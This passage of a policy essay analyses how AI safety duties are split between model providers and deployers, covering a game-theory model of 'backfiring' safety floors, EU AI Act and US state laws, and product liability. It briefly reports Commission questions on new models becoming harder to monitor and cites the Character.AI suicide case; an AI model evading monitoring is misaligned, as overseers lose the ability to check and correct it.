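If open models trail closed ones by half a year, companies that get early access to a closed model with new hacking abilities would have that long to fix their software before anyone could download something comparable. A gap that short would make early-access programmes like Glasswing more urgent, and restrictions on closed models would mostly delay the spread of dangerous abilities. The benefits of open release probably outweigh the risks when a model is no more dangerous than those already available to download, since withholding it would protect almost nobody. The few developers whose next release would make a new dangerous ability available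 to everyone face the difficult decisions, and they should have to publish tests of tampered versions of the model before releasing it.

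## How a safety rule for one company changes the other's effort

Lawmakers who want safer AI products have to choose which company to regulate, and many start by asking who could prevent the harm most easily. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this idea its best-known form in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), which argues that the cost of accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them for the least money. That party then has a reason to prevent any accident that would cost more than preventing it.

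The idea still shapes AI policy. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) advise governments on where to intervene by looking for the actor best positioned to prevent a harm. This approach works well when one company can do nearly all the work of prevention. A provider can block nerve agent instructions in every product that uses its model, so it should have that duty.

Preventing many harms takes care from two parties, which economists call bilateral precaution. For example, a road is safest when drivers slow down and pedestrians look before crossing. The economist Steven Shavell analysed such cases between an injurer and a victim in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), but two companies in a supply chain can face the same problem.

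Suppose a chart summariser that omits allergies would cause $100,000 of harm a year if nobody took any care. The provider can test its model more thoroughly on clinical notes for $20,000, and the software company can add an allergy check for $15,000. (These numbers are illustrative.)

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
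| Provider only | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Software company only | $15,000 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Both | $35,000 | $10,000 | $45,000 |

The software company is the cheapest avoider, since it can prevent more harm for less money. But if the law makes it pay for all the harm and requires nothing of the provider, the provider has no reason to spend the $20,000, and the total cost stays $10,000 higher than necessary. The software company could offer to pay for the provider's testing, but it would have trouble checking whether the provider had done the work.

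Benjamin Laufer, a researcher at Cornell Tech, makes a similar objection in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* He compares AI rules to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient and asks nothing of their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own quality controls, knowing that restaurants will check the food. In his view, people who debate which single actor is best placed to prevent harm overlook how a rule for one company changes what the others do.

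### A game between a provider and a deployer

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari modeled this argument as a mathematical game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). *PNAS* published a revised version under the same title in 2026.

A regulator first announces a safety floor, a minimum level of safety, for the provider, the deployer or both. The provider then builds a model with some level of safety. The deployer sees the result and may add more safety. The two companies split the revenue from the product, but if either walks away, both get nothing. The full game also includes performance, such as how well the tool summarises notes, but safety alone is enough to show how the argument works.

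Each company wants the highest payoff, meaning its share of the revenue minus what it spends on safety:

Provider's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Deployer's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Safety of the model when the provider hands it over | The provider chooses it |
| β₁ | Safety of the finished product, including the provider's part | The deployer chooses it, and can't go below β₀ |
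| r | Revenue for each unit of safety in the finished product | 1 |
| δ | Provider's share of the revenue | 0.5 |
| c₀ | How expensive safety is for the provider | 1 |
| c₁ | How expensive safety is for the deployer | 1 |

The costs are quadratic, so twice as much safety work costs four times as much. This is a reasonable approximation if early tests catch the obvious faults and each later improvement takes more effort. Quadratic costs also mean that two companies can reach a given level of safety more cheaply by sharing the work. One unit costs 1 if a single company does it all, but 0.5 in total if each does half.

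The deployer moves last, so the game is easiest to solve by starting with its decision. Without regulation, each extra unit of safety earns the deployer 0.5 in revenue. It adds safety until the next unit would cost more than that, which happens at 0.25 however much the provider has built. The provider knows this, faces the same costs and revenue, and also builds 0.25. Total safety is 0.50, and each company's payoff is 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

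### How a weak floor lowers safety

Suppose the regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach 0.49, slightly less than the two companies already achieve. The provider can then get away with doing no safety work, because the deployer has to reach 0.49 by itself or leave the market. Half the revenue from a product with 0.49 of safety is 0.245, and the provider has no costs, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245. The deployer earns the same 0.245 but spends 0.49² = 0.2401, which leaves it about 0.005, barely enough to stay in business. The product is also less safe than before the rule.

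Without the rule, this strategy wouldn't work. If the provider built nothing, the deployer would still add only 0.25, and the provider's payoff would be 0.125. With the floor in place, the provider can leave a gap and count on the deployer to fill it. Laufer and colleagues call the resulting drop in safety "backfiring".

Their formulas also give the results of other rules. In this table, revenue is always split equally.

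| Rule | Provider builds | Deployer adds | Total safety | Provider's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider floor of 0.25, deployer floor of 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Provider floor of 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| Deployer floor of 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
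| Provider floor of 0.50, deployer floor of 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule for the provider alone never backfires in this game. The provider works on the product first, so it can't rely on anyone's earlier work, and the deployer adds its usual 0.25 regardless. The third row shows that a provider floor can be useful even at a level the provider would have reached voluntarily, because it stops the provider from doing less once the deployer has a floor. The provider is no worse off than it would be with no rules.

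A strong floor on the deployer alone raises safety. At 1.00, the product is as safe as it is with floors on both companies. But the provider does just enough safety work to keep the deployer from quitting, and it takes all the profit. Together the companies spend about 0.59 on safety, compared with 0.50 when they share the work equally. A provider that cared only about its payoff would lobby for this rule over every other rule in the table. That is a reason for lawmakers to be suspicious when large AI companies ask them to regulate "uses" rather than models.

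With floors of 0.50 and 1.00, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. An informal agreement couldn't have achieved this. If the provider built 0.50 on the strength of the deployer's promise, the deployer would do better to break it and add only 0.25, which would raise its own payoff to 0.3125 and cut the provider's to 0.125. The provider expects this, so it never builds the 0.50. A law that binds both companies lets each rely on the other. Even floors of 0.30 and 0.60, slightly above what the companies would do anyway, raise each payoff to 0.21.

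An equal, fixed split of revenue is a simplification. In the worked example in Laufer and colleagues' 2025 version, the companies learn about the floor of 0.49 and then agree on the split with the highest combined payoff. The provider takes about 88% of the revenue, and each company adds 0.245 to safety, which again totals 0.49. The provider's payoff rises to about 0.37, and the deployer's falls to zero. A real deployer would probably reject that deal, but the 2026 version also includes two bargaining rules that give weight to how each company fares, and some floors still backfire under both.

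### Which floors backfire

A floor can lower safety only if it is at or below the level of safety the companies would reach without it. A deployer that obeys a floor of 0.60 can't ship a product with less than 0.60 of safety. In the example, any floor above 0.50 therefore raises safety, until the floor is so expensive to meet that nobody builds the product. If the rule applies only to the deployer, that happens when the floor is above 2.0.

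Very low floors don't backfire either. If the provider cuts its work from 0.25 to zero, it saves 0.0625 in costs but loses half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety the product loses, so it gains only if total safety falls by less than 0.125. In the example, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 therefore backfire, and lower floors have no effect.

Laufer and colleagues found that this range narrows as the deployer's share of revenue grows. These are the ranges when costs and revenue per unit of safety are all 1:

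| Deployer's share of revenue | Deployer floors that backfire | Largest possible fall in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 0.30 to 0.50 | About 40% |
| 50% | 0.375 to 0.50 | 25% |
| 80% | 0.45 to 0.50 | 10% |

A provider with a small share of the revenue doesn't build much safety to begin with, so it saves little by cutting back.

For the safety-only game, Laufer and colleagues proved that some floor reduces safety whenever costs are quadratic and both companies get part of the revenue. Their theorem for the full game also assumes quadratic costs, and it covers every case in which both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. It holds whether safety work makes performance work cheaper, more expensive (up to a limit), or neither. The theorem shows that a harmful floor exists, but not that it is far below the unregulated level or that regulators would be likely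 to choose it. In 49,686 simulated games with different floors and revenue splits, the harmful floors fell in a narrow range and reduced safety modestly, while a wider range of floors benefited both companies.

Although the band of harmful floors is narrow, regulators may set a floor inside it because they don't choose floors at random. A regulator that wants to avoid burdening business may set the minimum slightly below what careful companies already do, which is where the harmful band lies. Once the rule is in force, the regulator also can't measure how safe the market would be without it. Adding a provider floor at about the level of current practice is a low-burden precaution against this mistake, provided the regulator can work out what current practice is.

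### Does safety work add up?

In the game, a unit of safety from the deployer counts exactly as much as one from the provider. This is a fair description of some work on accuracy. For example, the provider can train its model to notice allergies, or the medical software company can compare each summary with the allergy list, and a hospital may not care which of them did it. A weak accuracy rule that applies only to medical software companies could plausibly lead a provider to spend less on clinical testing.

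Filtering fits the game less well. A deployer can rent a moderation service to replace a provider's general content filter, but it can't replace a probe that reads the model's internal activations, or a classifier that the provider built with nuclear weapons experts. If the rule requires protection that only the provider can supply, a provider that cuts its work makes the product unsellable and loses revenue. A rule that lets the deployer count a rented filter as equal to the provider's is more dangerous, because the product would still meet the floor on paper while real protection fell further than the game predicts.

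The game is a poor guide to monitoring across many apps. If a misuser spreads an attack over 50 products, each deployer sees only the part in its own product, however much effort it makes. The companies' efforts can also reinforce each other. A rule that made deployers send a common code for each user would make the provider's monitoring more effective, so the provider might well do more of it. But monitoring can also move from one company to another. Amazon's staff now review flagged prompts to Claude Fable on Bedrock, which Anthropic did at first. A rule that made cloud hosts responsible for reviewing flagged prompts might therefore lead providers to review fewer themselves.

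Access control usually needs both companies. The provider checks that an organisation is real, and the organisation checks its staff. If the provider skips its check, a fake hospital can vouch for its own fake doctors, and stricter staff checks at honest hospitals won't prevent that. Treating safety as the sum of the two checks is misleading here because one can be worthless without the other.

The deployer in the game also can't make the product less safe, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledged in a June 2025 version that further training can weaken safeguards. If a deployer retrained a model to meet an accuracy rule and accidentally weakened its refusals, a single number for safety would not show that accuracy had improved while refusals had worsened.

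### Who pays for safety, and who checks it

The game assumes that safer products earn more money. Hospitals will probably pay more for summaries that don't omit allergies. But they have much less reason to pay for a filter that protects strangers from misuse. A strict filter can also drive customers away, as the storage rule for Claude Fable 5 drove away some banks and law firms.

If customers paid nothing for a type of safety, neither company in the game would provide it without regulation. The provider would have no voluntary work to cut, so even a weak floor on the deployer could only help. In the game, then, backfiring is less of a worry for misuse that harms outsiders. Real providers also build misuse filters to protect their reputations and avoid government action. If a law put the blame on deployers, providers might feel less of this pressure. The game leaves out reputations and lawsuits,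 so it can't be used to estimate the size of this effect.

The assumption of perfect enforcement matters more. When the deployer faces the 0.49 floor and the provider builds nothing, complying gives the deployer a payoff of about 0.005. Ignoring the rule and adding its usual 0.25 gives it 0.0625, unless someone catches it, and leaves safety at 0.25, half the unregulated level. A provider that expected cheating would be more careful, but not necessarily by much. Building nothing is still better for the provider than building 0.25 if it thinks the deployer is more than about 52% likely to comply.

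A weak minimum standard for deployers does the most damage when enforcement is strong enough that providers rely on the standard but weak enough that many deployers ignore it. This is a realistic worry when a handful of inspectors must cover thousands of deployers. Inspecting a few large providers takes much less work.

### More than one company on each side

One provider usually serves many deployers with the same model, so the formula in the 2026 version adds up the provider's revenue from all of them. If the example had a second deployer, with a tool for law firms and the same costs and revenue split, the provider's safety work would earn money from both products, and without regulation it would build 0.50. Each deployer would add 0.25, bringing both products to 0.75.

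If a rule sets a safety floor of 0.74 for the medical tool alone, the provider's best response is to cut its work to 0.25, which raises its payoff from 0.50 to about 0.56. The medical company makes up the difference to bring its tool to 0.74. The legal tool, which the rule doesn't cover, falls from 0.75 to 0.50. If more unregulated deployers joined and the medical floor were again 0.01 below the unregulated level, each unregulated product would still lose 0.25, though from a higher starting point. A regulator that checked only the medical tool would see a drop of 0.01 and miss most of the damage.

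A single floor can also affect industries differently. Laufer and colleagues illustrate the game with a provider that serves healthcare, law and finance. A common floor on deployers made two of the three products less safe in the 2025 illustration and all three less safe in the 2026 illustration, which used different numbers. These examples support Wang and colleagues' advice that policymakers use constraints across the whole AI ecosystem when they choose whom to regulate. A health regulator has no authority over legal software, but its rules could still change the model that software is built on.

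Competition should discourage providers from cutting safety work. If one did, deployers facing a floor would have to spend more to use its model, and some would switch to a rival. Laufer and colleagues think healthy competition could plausibly reduce backfiring, though they leave the question to future work. Switching can be quick, as when Elation changed providers in a few weeks, but Elation switched because its old model was slow, which is easy to measure. A deployer can't easily see that a provider has cut back on safety testing, and providers have been disclosing less about their models. Competition is therefore a better safeguard for qualities a customer can test, such as accuracy on medical notes, than for rare and dangerous misuse.

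### Evidence from other industries

Laufer and colleagues don't measure the effects of any AI law. They write that there were few examples of AI safety regulation's effects to observe when they submitted the paper, and they offer some comparisons from other industries.

The oldest example concerns two online services of the 1990s. CompuServe didn't moderate what its users posted, while Prodigy hired moderators. When users of both services posted defamatory material, one court held Prodigy liable because it moderated, and another found CompuServe not liable. Congress passed Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what their users publish, partly because it feared that these rulings would discourage moderation. The episode is good evidence that badly designed legal duties can discourage care. But Prodigy was penalized for moderating, whereas the provider in the game faces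 no penalty for its effort and cuts back because another company has to do the work.

California's Proposition 22 gave app-based drivers modest benefits while classifying them as independent contractors. Platforms spent record amounts to pass it. One study estimated that drivers' hourly earnings could fall well below the state minimum wage after counting idle time and expenses. This fits the prediction that the larger company gains from a weak rule that leaves most of the burden on others. But the case provides little evidence about safety, and the platforms may have spent the money simply to avoid the cost of treating drivers as employees.

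Amazon's relationship with its delivery contractors is the closest match to the game. Investigators documented fatal crashes involving these firms and described strict Amazon policies that put them under pressure. Amazon denies liability and argues that the contractors are responsible. Labour regulators have proposed "joint employment", under which companies that shape the terms of the work share the duties, much like floors on both companies. But the investigations don't test the central prediction, because they can't show whether Amazon would have spent more on safety if its contractors had had no legal duties.

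A direct test would compare how well a provider's models did work that either company could do, before and after a rule for deployers took effect. For medical software, researchers could give each version of the model the same patient charts, without the deployer's software, and count the allergies it omitted. They would then run the charts through the finished products. If the products stayed close to the legal minimum while the models got worse, or stopped improving on this task but kept improving on others, that would be good evidence that providers had reduced their own effort because of the rule.

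## How EU and US statutes divide the duties

Laufer and colleagues' game predicts the most trouble when a law sets a safety floor for the deployer alone. The EU's AI Act sets floors for both model providers and downstream companies, but they cover different subjects and start at different times. The rules for model providers have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Most rules for companies that build or use high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In the United States, California and New York regulate the largest model developers, while Colorado regulates companies that make or use software for decisions about people.

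### Model providers in the EU

A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it for the companies that build on it. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own legal duties, though the provider can still protect its trade secrets. The provider must also keep technical documents, including test results, ready for regulators. Open-source models that carry no systemic risk are exempt from both requirements. All providers, including those with exempt models, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

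For a chart summariser sold in Europe, the model provider would have to describe the model's limitations to the software company, but it wouldn't have to test whether the model leaves allergies out of summaries. It also wouldn't have to give the hospital any documentation, because it only owes documentation to companies that build systems.

Providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, must also test them with simulated attacks, assess and reduce risks to the EU as a whole, protect the models from cyberattack, and report serious incidents without undue delay, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers.

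A voluntary code of practice covers filters, usage logs and customer checks, which Article 55 doesn't mention. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code in detail. A provider that follows it must assess at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. If a risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model until it has added safeguards, which can include access controls and a staged release.

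The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) specifies that codes of practice grant no presumption of compliance, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the code creates one. A provider can use the code as evidence, but the Commission can still find the provider's safeguards too weak.

### Builders and users of high-risk systems

The Act's most detailed rules apply to high-risk systems, a category that depends on what a system is for. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, or because they help to keep such products safe. Others are high-risk because of their purpose, which must fall in one of eight listed areas, including hiring, education and the justice system. Many AI products are in neither group. The chart summariser would probably be high-risk only if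 it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

A company that builds a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as it is in use, make it suitably accurate and robust, and state its accuracy in the instructions. EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the legal text, also lists duties to complete a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) before sale, register the system, keep logs and correct faults.

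The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of the organisation that uses the system. The organisation must follow the instructions, put competent people with real authority in charge of oversight, monitor how the system works and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the regulator. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the regulator. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them, and organisations must tell people when a system in one of the listed areas helps make decisions about them.

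These duties start on December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and on August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems already on the market by the December date come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. This gives companies a reason to launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and then avoid making substantial changes to it.

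The accuracy requirement applies to the company that builds the high-risk system (the "deployer" in Laufer and colleagues' game). The model provider has to disclose the model's limitations, but it doesn't have to meet a minimum accuracy on tasks such as reading CVs. In the game, a weak minimum that applies only to the deployer can lead the provider to reduce its own effort. The documentation duty helps a little, because the builder might notice worse results in newer documents if they cover its task.

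### A duty to filter some images

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also banned any system intended to produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people who haven't consented. The ban extends to systems that foreseeably produce such images without significant technical modification, unless those systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The Omnibus's examples of safeguards, which include content filtering, usage restrictions and ways to detect abuse, closely match the three duties. Providers can choose among them, but the combination has to work reliably and take foreseeable misuse into account.

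Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such images. A photo studio may use an editing tool with poor filters for ordinary portraits, and it isn't at fault if the tool accidentally produces a forbidden image. The company that puts the tool on the market has to filter out these images, while the studio has to avoid deliberate misuse. This split is sensible because the harm is unacceptable in almost every setting.

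The ban regulates AI systems, though, and the studio's tool may run on a rented image model. In that case the toolmaker is responsible for the safeguards, even if it relies on a filter from the model provider that it can't inspect. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that free and open-source systems aren't exempt. But under the Omnibus, the assessment of a provider's response to misuse takes into account how the provider released the system.

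### How a deployer becomes the provider

A company can buy an ordinary AI system and end up with the legal duties of the company that made it. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the company does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can divide the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards.
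- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the legal provider of that system, but it must cooperate closely with the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this includes supplying technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider targeted technical access for testing. The original provider can still protect its trade secrets. These duties don't apply if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

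Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a system, model, tool or service. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of open general-purpose models are not. A company that publishes a model's weights probably can't sign an agreement with everyone who downloads them, though it might try to put the terms in its licence. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms, which would mostly help small companies that can't negotiate with a large provider.

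Modifying a model rather than a system falls under separate guidelines, with their test of one-third of the original training compute.

### A chatbot becomes a recruitment screener

Suppose a staffing agency uses a general chatbot to tidy up job ads. The agency is a deployer with no high-risk duties. It then gives the chatbot standing instructions to score every applicant's CV out of 100, and its recruiters interview only the top 20. CV screening is a high-risk use, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations and What Enterprises Must Do*. Because the agency has changed the chatbot's purpose, it is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system once the rules apply.

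Before using the screener, the agency would have to assess its risks, document how it works, measure its accuracy and complete the conformity assessment. It needs the chatbot company's help to do this, and could ask for the technical documents and for known faults, such as scores that depend on the order in which the CVs appear. It could also ask for access to a version of the system that stays the same, so that it can submit the same 500 CVs twice with only the names changed.

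If the chatbot company had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, it could refuse all three requests. One sentence in the terms of service is enough to do this, so many providers will be tempted to add one. It is fair to argue that a company shouldn't have to support a use it has forbidden, but a refusal would leave the agency with a full set of legal duties and no practical way to meet them. That might deter a careful agency, but a careless one would go ahead anyway.

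Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials otherwise indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. If a chatbot company's instructions show a recruiter ranking candidates, its product could therefore count as high-risk. A provider that allows such uses under conditions would also struggle to claim the exemption from helping the agency. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, permits candidate ranking if a qualified person reviews the result.

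The agency might also argue that the rule on written agreements, read literally, could entitle it to information even after the chatbot company had ruled out use in hiring. The rule covers anyone who supplies an AI system used in a high-risk one, with no exception for suppliers that disapproved of the use. But a court might well decide that suppliers don't have to sign agreements to support uses they prohibit.

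If a software company built the screener on a model it rents through an API, it would be the screener's provider from the start, whether or not it had changed a purpose set by another company. The software company would get documentation from the model provider under Article 53 and a written agreement under Article 25. The staffing agency would then be only a deployer, responsible for oversight and record-keeping.

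A recruiter who pastes a single CV into a chatbot and asks for an opinion is harder to classify. The recruiter is using the chatbot to judge an applicant, and Article 25 sets no minimum number of uses, but it's doubtful whether this changes the system's intended purpose. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Article 25, which could settle such cases. The May draft covers the related question of which systems are high-risk.

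Changing model providers could also become slower. Elation connected a new model to its summariser in three days. If the maker of a high-risk screener connected a new model after December 2027, it would probably have to check whether the change was a substantial modification, and might need a new conformity assessment. This would make it harder for companies to leave a provider that had cut back on safety.

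### Enforcement in the EU

The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after those powers began, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to over 30 model providers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the Office, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

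In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

The European Commission describes technical dialogue with providers as "a first tool of choice", so a quick move to fines seems unlikely. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups urge the EU to follow up the requests with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. That is a serious weakness, because an answer to a questionnaire doesn't show whether a filter works. Testing a filter takes skilled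 staff, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the letter, that found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Companies that build on a model can also complain to the Commission about its provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers breaches of any duty in Articles 53 to 55, such as missing documentation or poor risk assessment. The complainant must explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint, and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach.

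The complaint channel should work best for missing documentation, which a software company can easily prove. The company would rarely have evidence that a provider had assessed systemic risks badly. It also has to identify itself to the Commission. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a provider might guess from the details who had complained. A company whose whole product depends on one model would hesitate to risk that relationship. Hospitals and staffing agencies that only use a finished system can't complain through this channel.

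Two regulators can also supervise a single product. The Omnibus gives the AI Office sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a provider's chatbot. But if a software company builds a recruitment screener on someone else's model, a national authority will usually supervise the screener while the AI Office supervises the model. If neither company admits that a fault is its own, the two regulators will have to determine together which company is responsible.

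### California, New York and Colorado

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, developers must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

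SB 53 doesn't require any filter, monitoring system or customer check. A large developer that promises to filter questions about weapons has to keep the promise, but the law lets it promise less. Publishing the frameworks puts some pressure on developers, since journalists and rivals can compare what each one promises.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, is similar. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither law imposes duties on companies like Elation, or on hospitals, that use someone else's model. In the game, a floor like this, for the provider alone, never backfires. But both laws target catastrophes and do not cover omitted allergies or biased CV scores.

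Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of AI systems used in hiring, lending and similar decisions to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In 2025 lawmakers delayed it to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. Developers still have to give deployers documentation about a system's intended uses and limitations. Deployers have to tell people that they use such software, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct wrong data and ask for human review. Because the law has changed twice, companies should check the current text before building a compliance programme around it.

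In Colorado, a rejected applicant could ask the staffing agency for human review as a legal right. Elsewhere in the US, an applicant may depend on the model provider's usage policy, but the applicant can't enforce that policy and the provider can hardly check whether the agency follows it.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law overriding many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so an override depends on Congress or the courts. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to surveys mentioned in Uuk's newsletter. Their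 majorities probably make a broad override harder to pass.

Supporters of a federal override argue that a company shouldn't have to follow 50 different state laws. This argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which affect thousands of deployers, than against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which cover a handful of rich companies and impose similar requirements. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, large developers would lose their main AI-specific safety duties under US statutes. They would still have to meet the EU's rules for models they sell in the EU.

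### Who has which duty

The table shows how each law assigns the three duties and information sharing. "Builder" means the company that makes a system, often using someone else's model.

| Law | Filtering | Monitoring | Use restriction | Sharing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, all general-purpose models | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Model provider informs builders, and regulators on request (open-source models without systemic risk are exempt) |
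| AI Act, most capable models | Model provider, where needed to reduce systemic risk | Model provider tracks serious incidents | Model provider, where needed to reduce systemic risk | Model provider reports incidents to the AI Office |
| AI Act, ban on abusive images | Builder | Builder corrects misuse it observes or hears about | Deployer may not use a system to make them | No specific duty |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2027 and 2028) | No specific duty, but builder must manage risks | Deployer monitors and keeps logs | Deployer follows the builder's instructions | Builder instructs deployer, deployer reports problems, original provider helps a new one |
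| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developer, if its framework promises it | Large developer, if its framework promises it | Large developer, if its framework promises it | Developer informs the public and the state |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Developer informs deployer, deployer informs the person affected |
| No duty under any of these laws | General misuse filters in ordinary products | Linking one misuser's requests across many apps | Checking the identity of ordinary users | Warning other deployers about a misuser or a fault |

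Most of the gaps in the last row involve several companies at once. The EU's rules for the most capable models come closest to covering a misuser who spreads an attack over 50 apps, because they require the provider to reduce systemic risks. But none of these laws requires the apps to send a shared identifier for each user, or a cloud host to pass on what it sees. Amazon's staff read flagged prompts to Claude Fable because of an arrangement with Anthropic that the two companies could change.

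Incident reports can also stop before they reach the company that could fix the fault. If a high-risk medical system omits an allergy and a patient is seriously harmed, the hospital will have to tell the system's builder and the regulator. Article 26 doesn't require anyone to tell the model provider, although the same fault may affect hospitals that use other products built on the model. The builder and the model provider could include a duty to notify the provider in the written agreement that Article 25 requires. If the AI Office included that duty in its model contract terms, many small companies would probably adopt it without negotiating.

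## Liability and contracts after harm occurs

Suppose a chart summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, a doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient is badly hurt. A regulator might eventually fine one of the companies, but a fine doesn't compensate the patient, who would have to sue. The doctor and the clinic are the obvious defendants, but the patient might also sue the software company and the model provider. The provider would reply that it never made a medical product. US courts have two old rules for such suppliers, one for makers of parts and one for makers of drugs.

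### Suppliers of parts

Under the component-part rule, a company that supplies a part is liable for harm from the finished product if the part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially took part in integrating the part into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. For example, if a ladder breaks because its maker used too few bolts, the company that supplied sound bolts isn't liable, though it might be if its engineers helped decide how many to use.

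A foundation model resembles a component, but it's hard to say when one is defective. A model that misses an allergy in one chart out of 1,000 may be excellent for drafting emails and unsafe for medicine. The provider would argue that the software company chose to use it in medicine and should have added an allergy check. The patient has a better case against the provider if it advertised the model for clinical work, or if the fault, such as ignoring text in the middle of long documents, would cause trouble in almost any product.

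A provider probably takes a substantial part in designing a product if it trains a custom model for a medical software company and helps write its instructions, but probably not if it sells the same API to thousands of customers. Unfortunately, this discourages providers from working closely with customers, because helping a customer test its summaries could later count against them. The rule easily covers the software company, which made the finished product and can't avoid liability by pointing out that the faulty part came from someone else.

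### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known attempt to apply this rule to a language model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. According to the complaint, he became addicted to it and withdrew from family and school life. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

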